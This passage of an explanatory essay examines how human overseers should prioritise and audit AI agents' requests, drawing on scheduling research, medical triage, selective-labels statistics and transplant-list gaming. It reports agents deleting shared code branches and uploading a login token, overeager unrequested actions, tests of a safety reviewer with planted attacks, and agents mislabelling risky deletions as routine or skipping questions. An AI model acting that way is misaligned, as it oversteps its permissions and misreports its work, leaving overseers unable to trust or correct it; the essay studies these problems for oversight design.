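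| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | not waiting |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, A should go first. When C joins the queue, B should go before A, although neither A nor B has changed.

In each row, the first period costs the same whether the manager answers A or B, so the choice depends only on the expected cost afterwards. Suppose only A and B are waiting. If he answers A while B's agent searches, there is a 90% chance that B will still need him, at a cost of 1.1, which gives an expected cost of 0.99. If he answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 25% chance that A will still need him, at a cost of 4.1, which gives an expected cost of 1.025, so answering A first is slightly better.

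C will need the manager whatever happens. If he answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B and C are both still waiting, a loss of 2.2, and a 10% chance that only C is, a loss of 0.6. The average loss is 2.04. If he answers B first, there is a 75% chance that A's agent finds its own answer and only C is left, again a loss of 0.6, and a 25% chance that A and C are both waiting, a loss of 5.2. The average loss is 1.75. It is now better to let A's agent search, because a successful search frees the manager for C.

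The correct order puts A above B in the queue of two, but B above A in the queue of three. A formula that scores each request separately gives A and B the same scores in both queues, so it must get at least one order wrong. This is true of every such formula, including stakes and loss from delay per minute of handling.

Wang and colleagues drew 4,000 random sets of three tasks like those in the example and kept the 3,942 with a clear preference between the first two. Adding the third task reversed that preference in 80 sets, or 2.0%, and changed the best decision in 32, or 0.8%. So separate scores nearly always give the right order in small queues of this type. In every set, the manager was always available and the agents had nothing else to do, so the percentages may not apply to a company's real queue.

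Scoring each request separately is exactly right when no agent can find its answer by searching and no agent has other work. The manager should then answer requests in order of how much harm delay does, starting with the greatest, which is Smith's rule for questions that take equally long. Requests for approval come close to this case, because an agent usually can't find permission in old records. Requests for clarification are further from it, because the tests, the emails or an earlier order may already contain the answer.

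### Pricing the overseer's time

To handle the other cases, Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest cost of each task with its own manager, and the lowest cost of each pair of tasks that share one. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's cost minus the sum of the two separate costs. If the manager is available half the time and two idle agents have delay costs of 4 and 1, the task with the lower delay cost waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The policy adds up these extra costs over all the pairs to estimate future costs, and in every period it picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest estimated total.

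They compared it with the best possible policy on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks:

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| same method without the prices of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| always ask, highest delay cost first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

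The pairwise policy saved 18% to 31% on average compared with the three simple rules that ranked lowest. It saved only about 1% compared with the same method without prices, but in a separate set of larger simulations this saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The gain came mostly from having agents search more and ask less, and deciding which questions reach the overseer mattered more than fine-tuning their order.

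Looking at agents in pairs can still miss congestion. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of other work, and each needs an answer that only the manager can give. He can answer one question per period. Any two agents can safely wait until their work has almost run out, but twelve can't, because their questions would all fall due together. If the pairwise policy breaks ties in favour of waiting, its total loss is 163, against 114 for a manager who starts answering immediately. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by breaking ties in favour of answering. They also prove that, when only the manager can supply the missing answers, the policy's loss is never more than twice the optimum.

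They then tested the policy with real language-model agents, which had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery limit. Searches returned packets of six documents, including outdated revisions and unapproved drafts. The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times and never mistook a decoy for the real limit. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than the version without prices. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, although the mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two versions cost exactly the same.

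The manager in this test was a script that always gave the correct limit. The model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the controller is given the true chance that a search will succeed and the true rate at which the manager is available. Wang and colleagues tested the controller with somewhat inaccurate numbers, such as half the true chance that the records hold the answer. The cost stayed less than 1% above the optimum on average, but reached 10.3% above it in the worst case. The worst case occurred when the controller's estimate of the manager's availability was too low, a condition in which the version without prices did better on average.

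The model also leaves out harm. Its agents never act on a guess, so an unanswered question only causes delay. The model doesn't cover the update that installs itself after ten minutes, or an overseer who approves something she should have refused. The proof about separate scores still holds, because it needs only one counterexample, but the savings apply only to questions that hold up work.

### Medicine also weighs benefit

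A clinician could object that triage already considers what treatment would change. On an ordinary day the ESI rates the patient's condition, but in a disaster the categories are different. ASPR TRACIE's *Triage During a Mass Casualty Incident*, a training module from the US health department, defines the usual ones in terms that translate easily into stakes and delay cost:

| Category | Patient | Stakes of treatment |
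|---|---|---|
| Minimal | expected to survive with or without care | low |
| Delayed | needs care that can safely wait | possibly high, with a low delay cost |
| Immediate | needs care now for a good chance of survival | high, with a high delay cost |
| Expectant | alive, with little or no chance of survival given current resources | low |

Expectant patients may be the most severely injured people at the scene, but responders don't treat them first. The flow chart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* separates them from immediate patients by whether they are likely to survive "given current resources". The same injury can therefore fall into either category, depending on how many ambulances and surgeons are available.

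Some methods also change the order of the other patients according to the resources available, so disaster medicine, too, can't always rank a case by looking at that case alone. *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents* criticises START, the most widely used standard, for using a fixed order that doesn't explicitly account for limited resources or for how survival chances change over time. *ReSTART* (2014) proposes giving delayed patients more priority over immediate ones as ambulances become scarcer. If immediate patients will lose their good chance of survival before help can reach them, the ambulances save more lives elsewhere. In the Sacco Triage Method, which Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008) describe in *Mass Casualty Triage*, a patient's group also changes with the resources available.

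Benefit also matters outside disasters. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* describes five priority levels for intensive care, the first of which is for critically ill patients who can benefit from it. Stakes therefore matter in clinical triage as a whole, but the everyday scale for emergency departments leaves them mostly implicit. This works reasonably well because seriously ill patients usually gain the most from prompt care.

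That connection between severity and benefit is much weaker for agents' requests, and good engineering can even reverse it. A careful company holds its agents' most dangerous actions until someone approves them and lets minor ones go ahead. The most dangerous actions then do no damage while they wait, so an overseer who ranks requests by severity spends her time on the ones that least need a quick answer.

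Changing a request's default can also change its stakes. One line of configuration can turn the $2,000 request into the $490 one, but there is no such setting for a bleeding patient.

Patients have a moral claim to care that requests don't have. Lerner and colleagues describe an Australian system, Homebush, that has a separate category for the dying so that they can receive comfort care. An overseer, by contrast, can delete an agent's question if nothing depends on the answer.

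### Who estimates what would happen otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same case without an answer, so someone has to estimate it. Disaster medicine hasn't solved this problem either. The developers of the Sacco method reported that it would save more lives than START, but the outcomes in their simulation were consensus estimates from six trauma experts. Lerner and colleagues point out that the same panel helped develop and validate the method, and that the patients' injuries did not come from mass-casualty events.

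Different people and systems have different parts of the information needed to judge how much depends on the answer to an agent's request. The software that enforces the default should supply what will happen if nobody replies, and when, because it already has those facts. The team that owns a database can best judge how much damage losing it would do. The probability that the action is harmful is the hardest part to estimate. In Dong and colleagues' system, the agent's own model supplies the equivalent by assigning a probability to each possible user intention, then predicting how the user would reply. If the model is confident and wrong, the agent will therefore put a low value on the question that would correct it.

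Using a separate predictor of errors avoids relying on the agent's confidence. Raghu and colleagues trained one predictor for the algorithm's errors and another for the doctors' errors. They found that better estimates of the doctors' errors would bring large further gains, so estimates of human error are uncertain too.

The sorting software will make mistakes as well, and the scores should allow for them. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) shows that, in a very busy queue, the scheduler should weight each predicted class by how often the classifier confuses it with others. Suppose the software labels a request routine, but waiting costs $1 a minute for only 95% of requests with that label, while the other 5% are urgent and waiting costs $100 a minute. The scheduler should score the request at the average, $5.95 a minute.

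The default also affects how much uncertainty about the chance of harm matters. Suppose the people assessing the update can only put that chance between 0.5% and 5%. If the agent proceeds when no one answers, a perfect answer is worth anything from $500 to $5,000. If the update is refused when no one answers, a perfect answer is worth between $475 and $497.50, because the company stands to lose only the benefit of a sound update. The uncertainty matters more under this refusal default if the overseer is right only 90% of the time about harmful and sound updates alike. Her answer is then worth about $398 if the chance of harm is 0.5%, but at 5% it costs the company about $73, and the company would do better to leave the request unanswered.

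## Can later events show whether a request was rated correctly?

One way to find out whether a software update has a 0.5% or a 5% chance of causing harm is to look at what happened after earlier updates. Hospitals check their triage ratings in roughly this way. These checks are wrong fairly often, but hospitals have much more evidence to use than a company that runs agents.

### How hospitals check their ratings

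Sax and colleagues had the records of 5,315,176 adult visits but no list of correct ratings, so five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first had to agree on what would count as a mistake. They sorted treatments into four grades, the highest being lifesaving care within an hour of arrival. A level 3 patient who then needed a treatment from the top two grades counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as overtriaged.

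By these rules, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, rating urgency too low in 3.3% and too high in 28.9%. Of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses had put 65.9% at level 1 or 2. The rest were rated as middle or low urgency, including some people with strokes at level 4. To test the rules, pairs of clinicians read 200 records without seeing the computer's results, and their conclusions matched those results 96% of the time.

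*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) compared nurses' ratings with a simpler standard. At a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, the treating physician entered a second rating at the end of each visit, knowing what the patient had needed. The physician's rating fell in a different band (high, moderate or low) from the nurse's in 16,426 of 96,071 visits, or 17%. Patients whom nurses had rated too low by this standard were more often admitted or critically ill, which suggests that the physicians' ratings had some validity.

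So the error rate depends heavily on the standard used to judge the ratings. Sax and colleagues cite earlier estimates for the same scale that range from 12% to 45%.

### Where the hospital record misleads

Suppose a woman arrives with a bad asthma attack and the nurse puts her at level 2. She gets a nebuliser at once, breathes easily within the hour, and goes home with tablets. A nebulised drug counts as one resource and tablets don't count, so the rules would class her as overtriaged. The nurse was right, but because the treatment worked quickly, later events don't show how urgent the case was.

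The rules also use facts the nurse didn't have. If a patient has a sudden, severe headache and a single scan shows nothing wrong, the rules count a level 2 rating as too high, even though it may have been the best rating anyone could have given when the patient arrived.

Resource use is also an awkward measure because the triage level influences what physicians order and whom they admit, as Hinson and colleagues point out, so a high rating can produce the tests that later confirm it. Physicians also differ up to twofold in how much they order. One might order only a blood test for a level 3 patient and another a blood test and a scan, and the patient would count as overtriaged only in the first case. Researchers don't agree on what counts as resource use, according to *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital*.

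A follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), applied the same well-tested rules to 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. When two physicians checked a sample of about 50 records by hand, they agreed with fewer than half of the overtriage labels. Some patients had a heart attack that the ambulance crew had already diagnosed, so they passed through the emergency department without any critical treatment there. Because they received none, the rules classed their level 1 rating as too high. The sample was small, so the share is rough, but the check clearly shows that the rules can label a correct rating as overtriage.

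The same study also found that ratings affect care. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, those rated too low waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. Among heart attack patients, a low rating made almost no difference to the first tests, because nurses in these hospitals quickly run a heart tracing on anyone who might need one.

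Hospitals do lose track of some patients. Sax and colleagues excluded those who left without being seen. Telephone triage loses track of more, because callers may never come in. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of telephone triage in England, found possible undertriage in 1,725 of 98,946 calls. One of its tests was whether a caller with a low urgency rating later came to an emergency department and was rated very urgent there. This test could not check the ratings of callers who stayed at home.

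It is also hard to confirm that a request's urgency was overrated. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a tool for which 53% of the patients rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. The tool may have overrated their urgency, or the patients may have ignored the rating.

### Selective labels

Hospitals have a treatment record for nearly every patient they rate, but when an agent requests help, the overseer's answer often determines whether there will be anything to record.

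Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Data have selective labels when people's decisions determine which results are observed. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases him. Judges don't release people at random, so the defendants with known results aren't a fair sample of all defendants.

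*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap in small loans. If a new scoring system was stricter than the loan officers, the repayment records showed whether the borrowers it would have rejected defaulted. There were no such records for the extra people a more lenient system would have accepted, because they never got a loan. Likewise, a company can test a stricter rule for agents on its past approvals, but it can't test a more lenient one on its past refusals.

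The stakes of a request are harder still to check, because only one of the two outcomes they compare ever happens:

| What happened to the request | What the company can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| overseer approved it | effects of the action | what a refusal would have prevented or cost |
| overseer refused it | delay, and whatever the agent did instead | effects of the action |
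| nobody answered, and the software blocked it | same as for a refusal | effects of the action, and what she would have said |
| nobody answered, and the agent went ahead | effects of the action | whether she would have stopped it |

Later events give only limited evidence about whether approved requests were rated correctly. Courts record which defendants fail to appear, but nobody keeps a similar record of what each approved agent action did. Serious harm is probably rare, since few agent actions are irreversible. It may also come to light late, as when an auditor asks for an archive eleven months after it was deleted, or nobody may connect it with the agent. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour, but it can include only incidents that people noticed, such as one agent deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another uploading an engineer's login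 token to an internal cluster.

The overseer can also change the outcome without refusing the request. Suppose she approves a database change on condition that the agent takes a backup first. The change goes wrong, the agent restores the backup, and nothing is lost. The request deserved its high rating, but in the record it looks like a routine approval that went well, much like the asthma patient.

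### Ten thousand requests

Suppose overseers answer 10,000 requests, of which 50 would cause harm if the agent went ahead. They refuse 300 and approve the rest:

| | Requests | Would cause harm | Harm that comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| Approved | 9,700 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 4 |

The company sees 4 harmful results in 9,700 approvals, a rate of 0.04%. The true rate among all requests is 0.5%, about twelve times as high. Refusals removed the more dangerous requests, which lowered the harmful share by a factor of about 2.4, to 0.21% of approvals. Nobody noticed 16 of the 20 harmful approvals, which lowered the observed rate by another factor of five.

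The company would also overestimate how many harmful requests its overseers stop. They stopped 30 of the 50, or 60%, and their other 270 refusals blocked something harmless. If the company assumed that every refusal was right, it would count 300 catches and 4 misses and conclude that they stop 99% of harmful requests. Sax and colleagues could count more than 1.5 million overtriaged visits, but the only signs of these 270 mistakes would be some delay and a few annoyed users.

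If the company then trained a model on this record to rank new requests, the model would have the same gaps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point about bail, where past decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. The gap is widest for actions that nobody allows. Anthropic designed the automatic reviewer in Claude Code never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. As long as the reviewer works, these requests produce no harmful outcomes, so a model trained only on outcomes would have no examples showing that they are dangerous.

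*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using decision-makers' consistency to fill this gap. If people refuse a certain kind of case every time, the model uses their agreement in place of the missing result. This works for leaked secrets, but it fails for any kind of request that everybody refuses out of habit, because the model then counts the habit as evidence that refusing was correct.

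### What statistics can recover

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a company assigns requests to engineers at random, and one engineer approves 97% of hers while a colleague approves 90% of his. The company takes her approvals and uses a candidate scoring rule to reject the riskiest ones until only 90% of all her requests remain approved. It can then compare the harm from those requests with the harm from the ones her colleague approved. Somebody could have observed every result the company needs, because she approved all of the requests the rule is choosing from. But the company can't use contraction to test a rule more lenient than she is.

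The company can only work out a best and a worst case for the requests that people refused and a new rule would approve. If the rule would approve 200 of the 300 refused requests in the example, it could, as far as the company knows, let through anywhere from 0 to 200 harmful actions, although the real maximum is 30.

A randomised trial provides better evidence. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing human decision-makers with and without AI assistance. Suppose a company sends 5,000 requests at random to overseers who see a risk score and 5,000 to overseers who don't. Each half should contain about 25 harmful requests. Both groups approve 4,850, but the group with the score approves 5 harmful ones and the other group approves 10. The company can infer, without seeing what any refused request would have done, that the group with the score refused about 5 more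 harmful requests and about 5 fewer harmless ones.

With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck, so a real trial would need many more requests. The two groups would also have to not affect each other, which is doubtful if their agents share systems or wait in the same queue. If only one harmful approval in five comes to light, the company would be comparing 1 discovered case with 2.

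Another approach is to assume that requests that look alike in the records are equally dangerous, whether people approved or refused them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers under a similar assumption, as long as every type of request has some chance of approval. Without that assumption, when the decision-maker knew things that nobody recorded, the paper can only narrow the range for certain measures of error. Companies can meet the assumption more easily than courts, because an agent's request, explanation and logs are already text. But it still fails if an engineer refuses a deletion because of something she heard in an unrecorded conversation.

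None of these methods finds harm that nobody noticed. For that, a company has to test its overseers directly or go back and look.

### Planted test cases

A company can add test requests to which it already knows the right answer to the queue, and intercept them before anything runs. It then learns how many of the dangerous ones its overseers or sorting software miss.

Medicine has a precedent in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, which built test cases from past triage failures. Several people entered each case into a symptom checker, for 390 trials in all. The checker gave the right urgency in 91% of trials and rated the urgency too low in 25. Two cases were rated too low in all seven trials. Such consistent errors are useful to find because someone can fix the question or rule that causes them.

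Anthropic ran a comparable test on its automatic reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the ones that got through. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Using the same attacks twice exposed the small step backwards, which the company would hardly have found in ordinary traffic. (Anthropic has tested people in a similar way, with a dangerous command planted among ordinary prompts.)

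Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, and the real rate could be higher or lower. Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But the blog gu-log (2026) summarises earlier tests in which the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of real overeager actions. The synthetic cases were apparently easier to catch. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different kinds of action, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

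Planting test cases also changes the queue. In the example, 50 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Adding 100 dangerous test cases would make harmful-looking requests three times as common, and overseers who see them more often may check more carefully. A company could plant fewer, but it would then wait longer for a usable estimate. The test cases can't show how common real harm is, however many the company plants.

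### Random second reviews

A company can estimate how common harm is by having a second person review a random sample of past requests, with more time and without seeing the first person's answer. The sample should include refusals. In the example, a careful second look at all 300 would show that most were unnecessary.

Approvals are harder to check because so few are harmful. A random sample of 500 from the 9,700 would contain one harmful approval on average, and there is a 35% chance that it would contain none. In that case, the company could only be fairly confident that the harmful share was below 0.6%, which allows for up to 58 harmful approvals when there are really 20. Reviewing the sample would take about 42 hours at five minutes per approval.

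The company can find more harmful approvals in the same hours if it reviews a larger share of the riskier ones. Suppose 700 of the approvals touched live systems or people outside the company, and these include 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewing 350 of the 700, and 150 of the remaining 9,000, would turn up about eight harmful approvals instead of one. To estimate the total, the company counts each harmful approval it finds in the first group twice, because it reviewed half of that group, and each one in the second group 60 times, because it reviewed one in 60.

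That last multiplier makes the estimate unreliable. Reviewers will usually find no harm in the second group, but a single chance find would add 60 to the estimate. Uneven sampling therefore estimates harm well only where the company already expects it. The second reviewer also can't see what a refused action would have done, so she has to estimate it, though with better information than the first overseer and perhaps clearer judgment.

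### Expert panels and model graders

Medicine has long relied on expert opinion. More than three-quarters of studies of triage accuracy used it, according to a review that Sax and colleagues cite, with experts reading medical records or judging simulated cases. A panel of engineers could rate agents' requests in the same way. They could assess the stakes directly by asking what would have happened if nobody had replied, which no log records.

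Panel members can agree with one another and still be wrong, because engineers who trained at the same company may share the same blind spots. In Sax and colleagues' work, rules matched clinicians' judgement on 96% of a general sample, but clinicians rejected most of the rules' overtriage labels among patients with three particular diagnoses. A panel might likewise rate requests about ordinary code changes well but requests about payments or access rights badly, so its ratings need to be checked separately for each kind of request. Panel members should also record their ratings before they learn what happened, since a deletion looks reckless once they know that somebody needed the data.

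Panels are slow and expensive, so companies turn to AI models as graders. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 was something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 was like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Among sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action with a harm score of 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

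This is valuable evidence because it comes from real use, and the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show that auto mode is more than twice as safe. Suppose each mode produced 100 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems also flagged 1,490 harmless sessions under manual approval and 4,070 under auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded or what share of each mode's sessions were flagged, so we can't rule this out.

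The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Users mostly chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work. Any harm that the safety systems failed to flag is missing. To get a rate for all sessions, Anthropic would also have to grade a random sample of the unflagged ones.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of how well Claude models review code, used models of the same family to classify the reviews, and notes that language models may favour output like their own. It also found that repeating a test twenty times could only show that a verdict changes less than about 16% of the time, and it did this for just one of the models. A company that relies on a model as a grader should therefore use one from a different developer where it can, run it more than once, and have people check a random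 sample of its work. If only 0.2% of approvals cause harm, a grader that wrongly flags even 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 97 false alarms in the example, against at most 20 real cases.

### When replay can supply the missing result

Much of this pessimism comes from medicine and the courts, where nobody can run a case twice, and it is arguably less warranted for software, where engineers often can. If an overseer refuses an update, the company can install it on a copy of the server, run a day of recorded traffic through it, and see what breaks. Doing this for a few hundred refused updates would show many of the outcomes that the refusals kept anyone from seeing, without putting any live system at risk.

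*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test system for coding agents that rolls back any command the approver blocks and gives the agent the reason. The researchers could change only the approver, so different approvers decided on the same commands. If two nurses rate the same man with chest pain, a hospital can't treat him according to each rating in turn and compare the results.

Logs also help a company trace damage back to the decision that allowed it, though imperfectly. Programmers have methods, known as SZZ, for finding the change that introduced a bug. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), the best of eleven methods was Claude Code, which needed about 50 seconds and 17 cents per run. About 23% of the changes it identified had not introduced the bug, and it missed about 22% of the changes that had. It had a complete history of every change to the code, and somebody had already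 found the bugs.

The objection is right about requests whose effects show up soon after the action and stay inside systems the company can copy. Edits to well-tested code, configuration changes, software updates and database migrations mostly meet both conditions. For these, a company may be able to check its ratings better than a hospital can.

Replay can only partly show whether a request for clarification was rated correctly. The company can produce the 3,000 invoices with and without tax and see exactly how they differ, but somebody still has to say which version is right.

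Replay is least useful when the result depends on people outside the company. A copy of the mail system can't show how a customer would have reacted to an email. If OpenAI had first replayed its model's contest entry in a closed copy of the contest, it would have seen that the entry was valid, but not that other contestants would go on to use the method.

The other obstacle is how long a check can take. If the engineer tested the storage agent's request by deleting a copy of the unused database and rerunning ninety days of queries, none would fail, because none of them touched the database. She would learn more by cutting off access to the real database while keeping its data. If somebody complains during the next year, she knows that refusing the deletion was right, and she can restore access in minutes. If nobody complains, the deletion would probably have been harmless, but she has to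 pay for a year of storage to find that out.

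## What if the requester gains by misstating its urgency?

A company that checked all its past ratings perfectly could still rank the next request badly, because people and agents change how they label requests in response to the ranking. Suppose the company announces that overseers will answer requests marked "urgent" first. The engineer's queue soon fills with requests marked urgent, including some about minor matters such as the layout of a settings page.

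Nobody has to lie for this to happen. An agent's label can be wrong because of how its developer trained it, what its user told it, or what it read along the way:

| Source of the distortion | Urgency too high | Urgency too low, or no request |
|---|---|---|
| training that rewards fast completion | the agent marks a question "blocking" because a quick answer lets it finish | the agent calls a deletion "routine cleanup", or guesses instead of asking |
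| a user who wants priority | the user tells the agent to mark everything urgent before a Friday release | the user tells the agent not to bother the security team |
| text from a third party | a supplier's email calls an ordinary invoice overdue, and the agent repeats it | an out-of-date manual describes a risky step as safe |

Understatement is usually more dangerous than exaggeration, because a request that needs careful review gets a quick review or none. If a developer scores an agent on tasks finished per hour, and each question takes ten minutes, training will favour agents that ask less, including when they should ask. Ranking requests by urgency can't correct for this, because questions the agent never sends aren't in the queue.

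### When the label is free

Suppose 100 requests arrive in a day and 10 of them are truly urgent. If everyone labels honestly, every "urgent" label is right. If half of the other 90 requesters also use the label, 55 requests have it and only 18% of those are urgent. If all 90 use it, the share falls to 10%, the same as among requests overall, so the label gives the overseer no information. A single requester can't fix this by dropping its false label, because its request would then go behind the other 99.

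Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the theory with a model in which a sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, but the two want somewhat different decisions. The sender's messages can still give the receiver information, but only rough information, and the further apart their interests are, the fewer distinct messages the receiver can believe.

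To adapt their standard example, suppose urgency runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each agent wants the overseer to treat its request as 10 points more urgent than it is. The overseer wants to treat each request at its true value, and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. Exact numbers fail because, if the overseer believed them, an agent at 50 would report 60. Two labels can work, with "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for the rest. The overseer treats low requests as 15 and high ones as 65, the averages of the two groups. An agent at exactly 30 wants to be treated as 40, which is 25 points from either average, so it gains nothing by switching labels. Agents below 30 do better with "low", and agents above 30 do better with "high".

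A bias of 10 points allows at most two labels. Three are possible only if the bias is below about 8 points, and five, as on the Emergency Severity Index, only if it is below 2.5. At 25 points or more, every label is uninformative. A user who wants to go first whatever the request has a bias well above 25 points.

The model covers one exchange with no later consequences. Colleagues who will need each other's help next week have another reason to be honest, so urgency labels in a small office may stay useful for longer than the theory predicts.

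### Intensive care and the liver list

People game priority systems in medicine too. The best-documented cases come from organ transplants, where doctors apply on behalf of their own patients and a patient's priority has often depended partly on what the doctors do.

Before March 2002, an American hospital could move a patient waiting for a liver ahead of patients outside intensive care by putting him in intensive care. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) repeats newspaper reports that some intensive-care patients at the University of Illinois Medical Center spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was available. The medical center was one of three Chicago hospitals that authorities accused of putting patients in intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the list, and the university paid a $2 million fine. All three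 hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties, according to *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018), an ethics paper from OPTN, the network that runs organ allocation in the United States.

On 1 March 2002, a new rule removed intensive care from the ranking. Patients now got their priority from the MELD score, which combines three blood tests and predicts the risk of death without a transplant. Snyder compared 5,221 liver transplants in the year before the change with 5,368 in the year after, and separated areas with a single transplant centre from areas where several centres competed for the same livers:

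| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in intensive care, all areas | 24.4% | 13.4% |
| Recipients in intensive care, one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients in intensive care, several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| MELD score of recipients in intensive care, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| MELD score of recipients in intensive care, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Intensive care use fell by nearly half after the change, although the average recipient was slightly sicker (20.0 on the MELD scale, up from 18.3). It fell much more steeply where centres competed. Intensive-care patients in those areas had been healthier than those elsewhere before the change, but not after it. One would expect this if competing centres had been using intensive care to move patients up the list. Snyder warns against concluding that competition caused the gaming, because areas with several centres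 may differ in other ways.

He also looked for signs that the wrong patients had been getting livers and found none. If healthier patients had been jumping ahead of sicker ones, the average sickness of recipients should have risen most in the competitive areas once the gaming stopped, but it didn't. His explanation is that each centre moved up its own sickest patients, so the order stayed about the same even though the centres filled a lot of expensive beds.

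### The 2018 heart rules

The liver reform ranked patients by blood tests instead of a treatment, but the ranking for hearts still depended on treatments. Its top level, status 1A, was originally for patients who would probably die within a week. OPTN reports that by 2018 it was not uncommon for status 1A patients to wait six to twelve months, and in many regions patients at lower levels were unlikely to get a heart.

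In October 2018, the United States went from three urgency levels to six for adults waiting for a heart transplant. A patient on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device in the main artery that helps the heart push blood, could now qualify for status 2, the second-highest level. Carmack and Messick (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a proposal for OPTN's heart committee, recall that people had warned that this rule would encourage doctors to use the pumps. The committee tightened the criteria but left pump patients at status 2 because their death rate was then similar to that of others at that level.

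Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared 1,567 patients listed in the months after the change with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier. The share of patients on balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points and the share with requests for an exception rose by 12, while the share on low-dose heart drugs fell by 18. They also applied the new rules to the earlier patients to estimate the share expected at each status level. The actual share at Status 2 was 14 points higher than expected.

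A few rogue hospitals can't account for this. *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* (Ran, Chung and Anderson, 2021) used the same approach on about 4,500 patients in each period at 96 centres. The centres listed 25.5% of patients at the top two levels, compared with an expected 7.0%, and 91 of the 96 were significantly above expectation. According to official statistics in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Colvin, Smith and colleagues), patients supported only by a balloon pump or only by ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) received 8.8% of heart transplants in 2017 and 33.1% in 2019.

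None of these doctors needed to report anything false, because their patients really were on pumps. OPTN's ethics paper defines manipulation as care that a patient doesn't medically need, which doctors begin or continue only to raise his priority, and it notes that no study had measured how common this was. The registries record treatments but not motives, and some doctors may have sincerely come to prefer the pump.

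Patients may even have done better under the new rules. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency patients who weren't on ECMO before and after the change. Use of balloon pumps rose from 12% to 42%, but the wait fell from 71 days to 19 and deaths on the list fell from 19% to 7%. Adding healthier patients to the urgent group would lower its death rate even if nobody's care improved, so the fall in deaths probably overstates the benefit, but the ranking still functioned.

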